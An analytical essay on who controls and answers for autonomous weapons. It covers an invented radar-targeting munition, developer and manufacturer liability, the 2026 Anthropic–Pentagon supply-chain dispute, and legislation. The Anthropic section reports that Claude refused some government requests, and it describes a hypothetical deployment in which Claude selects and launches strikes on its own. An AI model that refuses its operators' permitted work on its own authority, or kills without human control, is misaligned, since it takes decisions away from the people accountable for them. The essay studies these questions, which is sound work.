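In the invented case, a company's engineers had decided beforehand what the munition would treat as a target, so the brigade did not control that. Engineers build the target profile, collect the training data, set the threshold and write the updates, so they make some of the decisions about who gets hit before any soldier is involved.

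### Decisions made before delivery

Recognition software learns from examples that people have labelled. Somebody writes the instructions for the labellers, which may settle whether a radar counts as one when it is burnt out or has its antenna folded down. Somebody also chooses which other objects to include in the training images. If there are no weather radars among them, the software never learns how weather radars differ from military ones, and it will score a weather radar by the features the two share. The weapon can then attack weather radars even though nobody decided that it should.

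Setting the threshold involves a moral judgement about how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed target. Suppose the software gives each object a probability p of being an air-defence radar. Let M be the harm from missing a real radar and F the harm from striking something else. Attacking has the lower expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p being above F / (F + M). A designer who thinks a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed radar would set the threshold at 0.95, and one who thinks it is 4 times as bad would set it at 0.80. An engineer who lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 to catch more radars has changed that ratio from 19 to 4, even if nobody at the company discussed it.

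The probability also depends on the training data. Suppose half the objects in the training set were radars, and the software gives an object a 0.95 probability of being a radar, or odds of 19 to 1. If only one object in 100 in the search area is a radar, the same sensor readings give odds of 19 to 99, a probability of about 0.16. The engineers know the make-up of the training set and the brigade's intelligence staff know roughly what is in the area, so neither group can work out the real figure without the other.

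The company sets the targeting rule, but the rule's effects depend on where someone else uses the weapon. The company's share of control also depends on how precisely its customer specified the weapon. A ministry that sets the threshold for a match has made that choice itself, but one that asks only for a munition that finds nine radars in ten leaves the engineers to decide how many false matches to accept.

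### The engineer, the firm and the industry

An individual engineer may understand the weapon better than anyone else, but the tracing condition also requires the engineer to see that others may blame them for what it does. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, suggested making programmers aware of their moral responsibility.

Awareness helps only if the engineer has some power over the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can influence part of a process without controlling the process, because other parts matter more or because they cannot judge what the whole system will do. An engineer who tuned the infrared classifier may never have seen the code that combines its score with the radio signal, and may have no authority to delay a release. Still, an engineer deserves blame for keeping quiet about a change they know makes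 false matches 20 times as common.

A firm can do more than its engineers, because its managers can delay a release, pay for further tests and make sure the customer has read a warning. It has procedures for turning reports from several departments into one decision, so it can be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Its obligations remain when an engineer leaves. A firm also has reasons of its own. If it loosens a threshold because the customer's acceptance test counts only missed radars, the munition's behavior tracks the firm's commercial reason for passing that test.

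The industry has no common procedure. One company may make the sensor, another may train the classifier, and a third may assemble the munition. A trade association can lobby for all three but can't set a threshold for them, and an agreement among rivals to refuse certain military work could break competition law.

In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Other companies took on the work, and Palantir now makes the Maven Smart System, which US forces were using when a missile hit the Minab school. Google's decision changed what Google was responsible for, but nobody could decide for the whole industry, so saying that "industry is responsible" can only mean that particular firms are.

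### Prosecuting a developer

The International Criminal Court can't try a company because Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits its jurisdiction to natural persons, meaning human beings. France proposed including companies when states negotiated the statute in 1998, but the states could not agree. Some national courts can prosecute companies, but the International Criminal Court could try only individuals, such as a company's engineers or executives.

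A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, but engineers may finish a weapon years before the war in which it is used. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack's *Mind the Gap* (2014) identifies this timing as an obstacle to holding developers liable. The timing matters less if prosecutors charge the developer as an accomplice, since people usually help with a crime before it happens, and it matters less for software, because a company may send out updates throughout a war.

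In *Are Programmers In or Out of Control?*, the international lawyer Marta Bo asks whether programmers have causal control over the events that lead to a crime. She argues that their control begins in development and continues while others use the system. She counts foreseeable risks as within the programmer's control, though some risks may be so unpredictable that the programmer isn't responsible for them. On her account, meaningful human control can be a legal basis for tracing a crime back to a programmer.

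Causal control is not enough for a conviction, however. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge, and Article 25 requires that an accomplice who provides the means for a crime do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A company that sells a munition to make money, and hopes it will hit only radars, does not have that purpose.

Because developers see the whole fleet, they know the cumulative risk of error, which commanders usually don't. In the made-up example of the 200 trucks, the stricter threshold gives each mission a 2 per cent chance of a false match. Over 100 missions, the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. With the looser threshold, that chance reaches 98 per cent after only ten missions. The developer can be almost certain that the product will hit a civilian truck somewhere, while each commander can reasonably expect their own mission to go well. But the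 war crime of attacking civilians requires somebody to intentionally direct an attack at them. Being almost certain that accidents will happen does not make them intentional attacks, although it gives the developer a strong moral reason to warn the customer.

Courts have convicted suppliers who knew what their customers were doing. Bruno Tesch's firm supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, and in 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced him and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, asked whether the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, had been in a position to influence or prevent the supply, and the court acquitted him. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq the raw material for mustard gas. In both cases the buyer committed the crimes deliberately. A developer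 whose weapon kills by mistake is in a different position, but Drosihn's acquittal is still relevant because technical knowledge without authority was not enough to convict him.

### Suing the manufacturer

A civil claim does not require criminal intent, so it looks more promising for the families of people killed by a defective weapon. American law matters here because so many arms companies are American, and it limits such claims in two ways.

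*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) began when a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

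1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the United States did not.

The court reasoned that designing military equipment means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that judges should not second-guess the government's choice by making its supplier pay. It added the third condition because suppliers could otherwise benefit from hiding what they knew.

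The defence fits the idea of control quite well. If officials studied a threshold and approved it, they made the decision, and the company has a good claim to protection. If they asked only for a certain detection rate and accepted whatever the company supplied, the company chose the feature that caused the harm, and its defence is weaker. This also applies to off-the-shelf products, such as the court's example in *Boyle* of a helicopter that the government orders by model number, with no particular interest in how its hatch opens.

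The ruling in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) depends much less on who decided what. Relatives of some passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. US law bars claims against the government that arise from the military's combatant activities in time of war. The appeals court held that "time of war" does not require a formal declaration, and that the bar applies whether the crew hit the target they intended or a different one.

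The court then extended this protection to the companies. It reasoned that armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against in combat, and that allowing suits against the manufacturer would impose that duty indirectly. This reasoning is easier to accept for enemy sailors than for airline passengers. It also means that a manufacturer may escape liability even if it designed a system carelessly and no official approved the design. The court decided who could sue in an American court but did not decide whether the companies had done anything wrong.

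### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over how much say a supplier may keep in how the military uses its product. Anthropic's language model, Claude, could become part of a weapon, though it is not one itself. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described a deployment in which Claude independently classifies an object as a military target, determines that the object meets the criteria for attack and launches the strike.

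Anthropic and the Pentagon cooperated smoothly for two years before their dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

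In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that legislators did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, holding that removing the limits would contradict its values.

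On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of whom had ever raised them or would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare its services essential and compel it to provide them without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

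Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on two statutes, as the technology trade association CCIA explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and can't see the Pentagon's prompts. To make changes, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anybody uses it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

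That ruling left the designation under the second statute in place. A week later a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
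|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which concerns military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's influence on Claude | None after delivery | Restrictions that it trains into the model |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

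The statutes explain much of the difference. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas read neither word as implying a bad motive, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused a government user more than once. Anthropic had replied that it had no remote switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

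The two courts disagreed more directly about why the government acted. Lin stressed that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, pointing out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down (reproduced in Eugene Volokh, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, Reason, 2026). The timing can't show which judge was right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal of the contract term and a public criticism.

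Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act targeted deliberate subversion by deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

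### A supplier's influence as control and as a risk

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a restriction designers build into a weapon can help keep it under meaningful human control. But training a model to refuse a task is the kind of influence that the D.C. Circuit's majority treated as a security risk.

The two positions are compatible because the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. The Pentagon in effect holds that only its own reasons are relevant once it has bought a product. If so, it should also accept more responsibility. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or intervene in that use, so Anthropic could hardly be the controlling agent for any particular operation. It would still be accountable for how it trained the model and what it told the customer about the model's faults.

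A supplier that keeps more power takes on more responsibility. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. But if such a call had preceded a strike, an executive would have helped make the decision to strike and would share responsibility for it with the commander.

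A supplier's knowledge of its product is a separate matter from the uses it permits. Amodei's warning that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare is the sort of information *Boyle* encourages contractors to disclose. On the majority's account, the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for giving a warning, and a company could have given the same warning while agreeing to all lawful uses. Lin's account is more troubling for traceability, because if a supplier can lose its government business for publicly discussing its product's limits, other suppliers have a reason to say less about theirs. Commanders need that information to meet the tracing condition.

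### Who may limit the use of force

The democratic objection to Anthropic's position is that voters can't remove a company's board the way they can remove a president. In a democracy, elected leaders decide how the armed forces fight, within limits set by legislators and courts. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The objection does not depend on the company having bad motives. Even if one supplier's limits are wise, the next supplier's might not be, and soldiers could end up with weapons governed by several companies' policies.

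The government also made the practical argument that a soldier has to know before a mission whether the software will work. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. But a buyer that depends on a supplier may not want to rely on such assurances. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

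Anthropic's best reply is that declining to sell something for a particular purpose is different from directing the armed forces. It stated its limits in advance, and Amodei acknowledged that the government makes military decisions. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). "All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because states still disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons. A company that believes its product will hit the wrong people has a moral reason not to supply it for that use, even if the use is legal.

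The strength of the democratic objection depends on how the company exercises its influence. It is strongest against a supplier that secretly changes a system or decides on individual missions, since soldiers and voters could not tell who was in charge. It is much weaker against an open refusal, as long as the buyer can go elsewhere. The evidence is mixed on whether the Pentagon could. Hegseth said that it had many other suppliers, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and allowed up to six months to replace it. Even someone who fully accepts the objection need not accept the penalty, because a government can reject a supplier's terms without stopping other contractors from dealing with that supplier.

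### The manufacturer and the looser threshold

In the invented case, the manufacturer is the most plausible source of the reasons behind the mistake, because it chose the looser threshold that the munition applied. It did not choose the search area and may not have known that the brigade would search near a civilian weather radar. A war-crimes prosecution of its engineers would almost certainly fail, since none of them meant civilians to die. Moral blame depends largely on the test report. If the report stated the new error rate plainly, the company passed on what it knew, but it may still deserve blame for loosening the threshold without a good reason. If the report buried the figure in an appendix, the company and any engineers who knew this bear much more of the blame. An American court applying *Boyle* would ask whether the ministry had really approved the threshold or merely accepted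 the update, and *Koohi* might defeat the families' claim either way. The company controlled what the munition would treat as a target but not the mission, and perhaps nobody there expected to answer for the strike.

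## Can a legislature be the controlling agent?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include legislators among the people whose reasons may keep a weapon under meaningful human control. A legislature also has a claim to decision-making authority that no company has, because voters usually choose its members. But a legislature is far removed from any particular strike.

### Powers over war, money and information

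A legislature's largest decision is whether the country fights at all. The US Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, which it last used in 1942. It has since authorised particular conflicts instead, and it can repeal those authorisations. The December 2025 defence bill contained repeals of earlier war authorisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). British ministers can send forces into combat without a vote. They did not strike Syria in 2013 after the House of Commons voted against military action, but they joined strikes there in 2018 without first seeking its approval.

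Legislators also control the money. In the mid-2000s Congress repeatedly refused to fund a nuclear warhead for destroying buried bunkers, and the Bush administration dropped the project. Legislators can also use funding to get weapons sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost $92 billion above the president's discretionary request for areas that include munitions and drones.

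On autonomous weapons, Congress has so far mostly demanded information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists duties from three annual defence acts, all now in force:

- Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and explain it.
- Under the act for 2025, the secretary must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
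- Under the act for 2026, the secretary must notify the committees of any waiver issued under the directive.

Under the third duty, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the secretary has 30 days after issuing the waiver to explain why it was issued, which weapon it covers and how long it should last. The same section adds legal reviews to the yearly report. Congress thus learns of decisions after the department has made them, and a waiver can be in force for a month before any legislator hears of it.

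### The bills of 2026

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, members of Congress proposed writing human control into law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the main Senate bills, and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes one from the House.

| Bill and date | Sponsors | Main requirement on human control |
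|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, 17 March | Slotkin | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, 4 June | Kelly | Training and design that help commanders or operators understand the context in which a weapon operates |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, 8 June | Coons and Reed | Categories of AI capability according to how much human judgement each needs |
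| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, 8 June | Schiff | A designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, 17 July | Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Human oversight or approval of intentionally lethal uses and, for five years, a non-AI check of AI-generated targets |

The bills have had most effect through the annual defence bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee based its text on the Coons–Reed bill and took substantial parts of Kelly's. Under section 1647 of the committee's text, commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, keep its use lawful and understand the context in which it operates. The committee also adopted Slotkin's ban and removed the waiver. The House version mostly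 instructs the Pentagon to update its directive. President Trump had already ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite that directive.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The next text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. The Senate's limits remain proposals until Congress enacts a final version, although the reporting duties are already law.

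These bills place control with commanders and operators, and legislators have not proposed to hold it themselves. A clause in the Coons–Reed bill comes closest to an exception. It would exempt certain weapons from review if the defence secretary finds them safer and more reliable than the alternatives, a human supervises them continuously, and Congress is told of their intended use and does not object. This would give Congress a say over a particular weapon. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't bind the executive by a vote that never goes to the president for signature. An objection might therefore have no legal force unless Congress passed it as a law, which the president could veto.

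### The House of Lords inquiry

The most detailed parliamentary work on these weapons in Britain has come from the House of Lords special committee on AI in weapon systems, appointed in January 2023. *Proceed with Caution*, the report it published on 1 December that year, asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control at all stages of their life and put Parliament at the centre of decisions about them. It also warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability.

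The government replied in February 2024. It repeated that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons but declined to define them, which makes it hard for Parliament to tell whether a given weapon is fully autonomous. Peers debated the report in April. In November the Ministry of Defence issued a policy on dependable AI, on which Parliament did not vote. The committee could not press the government further, because special committees of this kind dissolve once they have reported.

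### From a statute to a threshold

Legislators can set a limit precise enough for engineers to build to. Since the end of 2007, US appropriations law has barred the transfer to other countries of cluster munitions if more than 1 per cent of their bomblets fail to explode, because unexploded ones kill civilians later. If Congress had written 5 per cent, different munitions would have qualified. The range of munitions the United States may transfer therefore tracks a reason that legislators supplied. In July 2023, however, President Biden bypassed the limit by using a waiver in another statute to send Ukraine cluster munitions that, by the Pentagon's figures, failed up to 2.35 per cent of the time.

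Rules on human control are much vaguer. Existing Pentagon policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The Senate committee kept the phrase but added some requirements to make it more specific. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills comprehensively defines meaningful human control, and asked how much time, information and independence an operator would need.

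A single word can change what a law covers. The Pentagon's definition requires that an autonomous weapon both select and engage targets by itself. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) requires only that the weapon can "identify, select, or engage" them. Read literally, this could include a missile launcher whose software finds the targets but whose operator approves every shot. Someone at the Pentagon would have to decide whether it does. Officials would then write regulations, lawyers would apply them to a weapon, and engineers would turn the result into settings. Each of them could add reasons that no legislator considered.

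Legislators also find it hard to check the result. Waiver notices go to the defence committees, and most members don't sit on those. The secretary may also put the sensitive part of a notice in a classified annex. Members who do read the notice depend on the department's own tests. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate committee wants to give that office more to do.

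### Whether a legislature has intentions

A weapon can follow a legislature's reasons only if the legislature has reasons. Like the board of officers in the targeting puzzle, a legislature has a fixed procedure for combining its members' votes, but philosophers dispute whether the outcome amounts to an intention.

Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the enacted words of a statute have authority, and that it is a mistake to look for a legislative intention behind them. Hundreds of members with different aims vote on a text and on amendments to it, and the resulting statute may match nobody's purpose.

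Suppose the condition in the invented case came from a parliament with three parties of equal size. The first wants the munition and takes "human control" to mean that a soldier launches it. The second wants the munition only if a person approves each target. The third doesn't want it at all, but supports the condition, hoping that a strict reading will make the munition useless. The first two parties vote for the money, and the last two vote for the condition. The parliament has now funded a munition under human control, but no majority agrees on what "human control" means.

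Real votes can be even harder to interpret. The U.S. House text of 8 December also contains a water resources act and a forestry act, so a member might vote for it because of a dam.

In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), Richard Ekins argues that a legislature can have intentions, though he agrees that they can't be found by adding up what members privately wanted. On his account, members share a standing plan to make law by agreed procedures. A bill gives them all a reasoned proposal, and when a majority passes it, the legislature intends what the proposal means. Similarly, members of an orchestra can intend to play a symphony together even if half of them dislike it.

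Ekins's account is convincing when a bill defines its terms. If the funding bill had said that human control means approving each target, members would have known what they were enacting, and the third party's hopes would not have mattered. But if the bill left the phrase undefined, the munition's designers would get little more guidance from Ekins's account than from Waldron's. The wording of the bill therefore matters more for the control of weapons than which philosopher is right.

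### Answering for a vote

A legislature as a whole can't meet the tracing condition, which requires an individual. A member of a defence committee might read a classified annex closely enough to understand a weapon's faults. But that member has one vote among hundreds, and probably expects to answer for a policy rather than for a strike.

The law encourages that expectation. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from having to answer in court for their speeches and votes, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 gives members of the British Parliament similar protection. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881), a man whom the House of Representatives had unlawfully jailed sued the members responsible and the sergeant-at-arms who had held him. The Supreme Court ruled that the members were immune for their votes, but that the House's order did not protect the sergeant-at-arms who had carried it out.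 This immunity usefully stops a government from prosecuting its opponents for how they vote, but it puts the legal risk on the people who carry out the decision.

The immunity does not extend to the International Criminal Court, where, under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, being a member of parliament does not exempt anyone from criminal responsibility. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent and knowledge, and a vote to fund a munition would rarely show either. International law attributes a parliament's acts to the state, so the state would owe any reparations. Members who pass a condition they know to be empty deserve some moral blame, even if no court can hold them liable.

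### The democratic argument

Legislators may be the right people to decide how far the armed forces can delegate killing to machines, even if they are poorly placed to control a weapon. An acceptable rate of false matches depends on how many bystanders' lives a military advantage is worth. Engineers can measure the rate and generals can judge the advantage, but neither has special authority to decide on everyone's behalf how to weigh the two. Legislators debate such questions in public, with the opposition present. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* makes the related point that governing AI in national security is not a matter for the executive alone. A statute is also harder to abandon than a directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite.

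But the people most at risk have no vote. The three people in the weather-radar truck probably lived in an enemy country, so the parliament overseeing the weapon had little electoral reason to care about them. Elected members may also want weapons with more autonomy and fewer checks. Britain's most careful inquiry came from its unelected chamber. These objections apply just as much to presidents and ministers, so they are a reason for international rules that no national majority can set aside, rather than for leaving the decision to the executive.

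The democratic argument establishes who should set the limits on a weapon, but not who controls it within them. Waldron, for example, is among the best-known defenders of legislatures, and thinks their statutes deserve respect because legislating is a fair way for people who disagree to settle on common rules. His defence doesn't require a legislature to have a single intention, let alone to understand a target profile.

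A legislature is therefore better described as a source of reasons when it sets testable limits, as Congress did for cluster munitions. Most of what Congress has enacted on autonomous weapons instead makes it an overseer, and a fairly weak one. It learns of waivers late, and its power to demand answers depends on the majority, which controls the committees that can issue subpoenas. The House Democrats who wrote to the Pentagon about the Minab strike were in the minority, so they could not compel an answer.

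### The parliament's funding condition

In the invented case, the parliament made the munition possible by paying for it, and could have refused. It is therefore causally responsible for the three deaths, as it would be for anything else the munition did. The condition it attached to the money had very little effect. A soldier launched the munition, so the ministry could say it had met the requirement of "human control". If the parliament had left the condition out, the company would probably have chosen the same threshold and the munition would have hit the same truck. The munition did not track the parliament's reason for imposing the condition.

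A more specific condition could have changed the outcome. Suppose, as in the example of the 200 trucks, that the munition wrongly matched one civilian vehicle in 10,000 before the update and one in 500 after it. The parliament could have withheld money from any software version that wrongly matched more than one civilian vehicle in 5,000 in an independent test. The old version would have met this condition, but the update would not. Members could have set the condition without reading any code, although they would have needed advice on which vehicles to include in the test.

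Notice to the parliament could also have come too late. The brigade released the munition 19 days after the update. If the ministry had been required to notify the parliament of every software change within 30 days, as the Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers, it could have met the deadline by sending the notice after the deaths. The parliament would have needed notice before the ministry accepted the update, and a committee with the time and expertise to object. Even then, the ministry would have decided whether the software passed, and the brigade would have chosen where to use it.

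## If control is spread over many people, is anyone responsible?

In the invented case, a company set the threshold, a ministry accepted it, a brigade chose where to search and a parliament paid. Each controlled something, but none controlled the strike as a whole. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions in such different ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

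Thompson thought that the usual responses distort the idea of responsibility. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish a minister who could not have prevented the outcome, or let the minister "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. Blaming the whole organisation treats careless and careful officials alike. He preferred to judge each person by whether something they did or failed to do helped bring about the outcome (the causal test) and how far they could have acted otherwise (the volitional test). Under the second test, ignorance or pressure may excuse someone partly.

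These tests rule out several familiar excuses, as Thompson (2017) showed in *Designing Responsibility*. An engineer is not excused because a colleague would have loosened the threshold anyway, since the same reasoning would excuse the colleague and everyone else in the department. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other action been enough to produce it. Ignorance of the danger to weather radars does not excuse an official who should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, even if nobody could have predicted this one. An officer who claims to have had no choice usually means that all the choices were bad, like those of Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship.

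### A full chain with nobody in control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon can escape control even though its makers know its limits and its users have no wish to misuse it. The programmers do not feel responsible for how the military uses the weapon, because they assume that commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept this responsibility, but they overrate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Nobody meets the tracing condition, which requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept the blame for its use.

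The commanders resemble the novice archer in Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), who may sincerely want to hit the bullseye but lacks the skill to guide the arrow there, and so is not in meaningful control of it. We can extend the example to the programmers by adding a bowmaker who knows that the bow pulls to the left but expects archers to allow for it.

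The invented case has the same structure if we suppose that the engineer who measured the new error rate had no say over the update's release, and that the ministry official who accepted the update filed the test report without reading the page on false matches.

| | Knew the new error rate | Expected to answer for strikes | Could have prevented this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | yes | no | no |
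| Ministry official | no | no | yes |
| Brigade commander | no | yes | yes |
| Member of parliament | no | no | no |

Every column contains a yes, but no row contains three.

One might object that the tracing condition also covers people who merely could understand these things. The official had the report, and anyone who approves weapons can work out that others may blame them if a weapon kills the wrong people, so the official may meet the condition after all. The programmers in the original example may meet it too, since nothing prevented them from realising that they might be blamed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on that example relies on what people actually thought, although their definition requires only that somebody could have understood.

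Which interpretation is better depends on what it is used for. The official can be blamed afterwards if they could and should have read the report, but preventing the strike required somebody to actually read it. The munition could therefore have been outside everyone's control when it hit the truck, even though somebody deserves blame for letting that happen.

### Sharing responsibility along the chain

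One answer is to divide responsibility among everybody who contributed. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argued that armed forces already do this through a hierarchy that distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits what each may decide. If an autonomous weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. Thompson's volitional test suggests how large each share should be. A manager who hid the error rate in an appendix could easily have acted otherwise and bears a large share, while a commander who received false figures bears a small one.

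The trouble is that individual shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm, which leads some people to blame groups instead. Thompson accepted that such a shortfall can happen in large disasters.

Seumas Miller took up collective responsibility in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. He holds that people who bring about an outcome together are jointly responsible for all of it, rather than each for a share. If two people push a car off a cliff, both are responsible for the whole wreck. Those two people have a common aim, however. The company, the ministry and the brigade all wanted a working munition, but it is a stretch to call the strike on the weather radar something they did together.

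Sharing responsibility also requires identifying everyone who contributed. Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes how agency in military AI spreads over many locations and networked systems, and treats this as a basic legal and ethical challenge rather than a straightforward problem to solve. Schulzke's chain of command does not reach all these places. For example, a brigade commander can't give orders to a supplier's engineers.

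If responsibility is shared, each of the four candidates for controlling agent may carry part of the moral responsibility. Legal responsibility works differently. A criminal court convicts or acquits each accused person separately, and a state that owes reparation generally can't reduce it by showing that a supplier was also at fault.

### Signing for the weapon in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed that one person accept responsibility before anyone uses the weapon. They agreed with Sparrow that it would be unfair to impose blame on a commanding officer for a machine's choices, but thought it fair if the officer had accepted the blame freely, knowing that the machine might behave badly. Under this "blank check", a president or general would answer for everything the machines did, even if only the prior agreement connected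 them with a particular killing. Accepting would be a condition of holding the office, and the person would also get the praise for successes. If nobody was willing to sign, they argued, the military should not use the weapons.

Champagne and Tonkens themselves compare this to scapegoating, but think that consent removes the arbitrariness. Consent does not remove the whole problem, because somebody who agrees to serve a stranger's prison sentence has not committed the stranger's crime. A war-crimes court could not convict a general based on a signature alone. Champagne and Tonkens respond that responsibility does not always need a causal link between the person and the act. That is easier to accept for compensation than for blame, since insurers routinely pay for accidents they did not cause.

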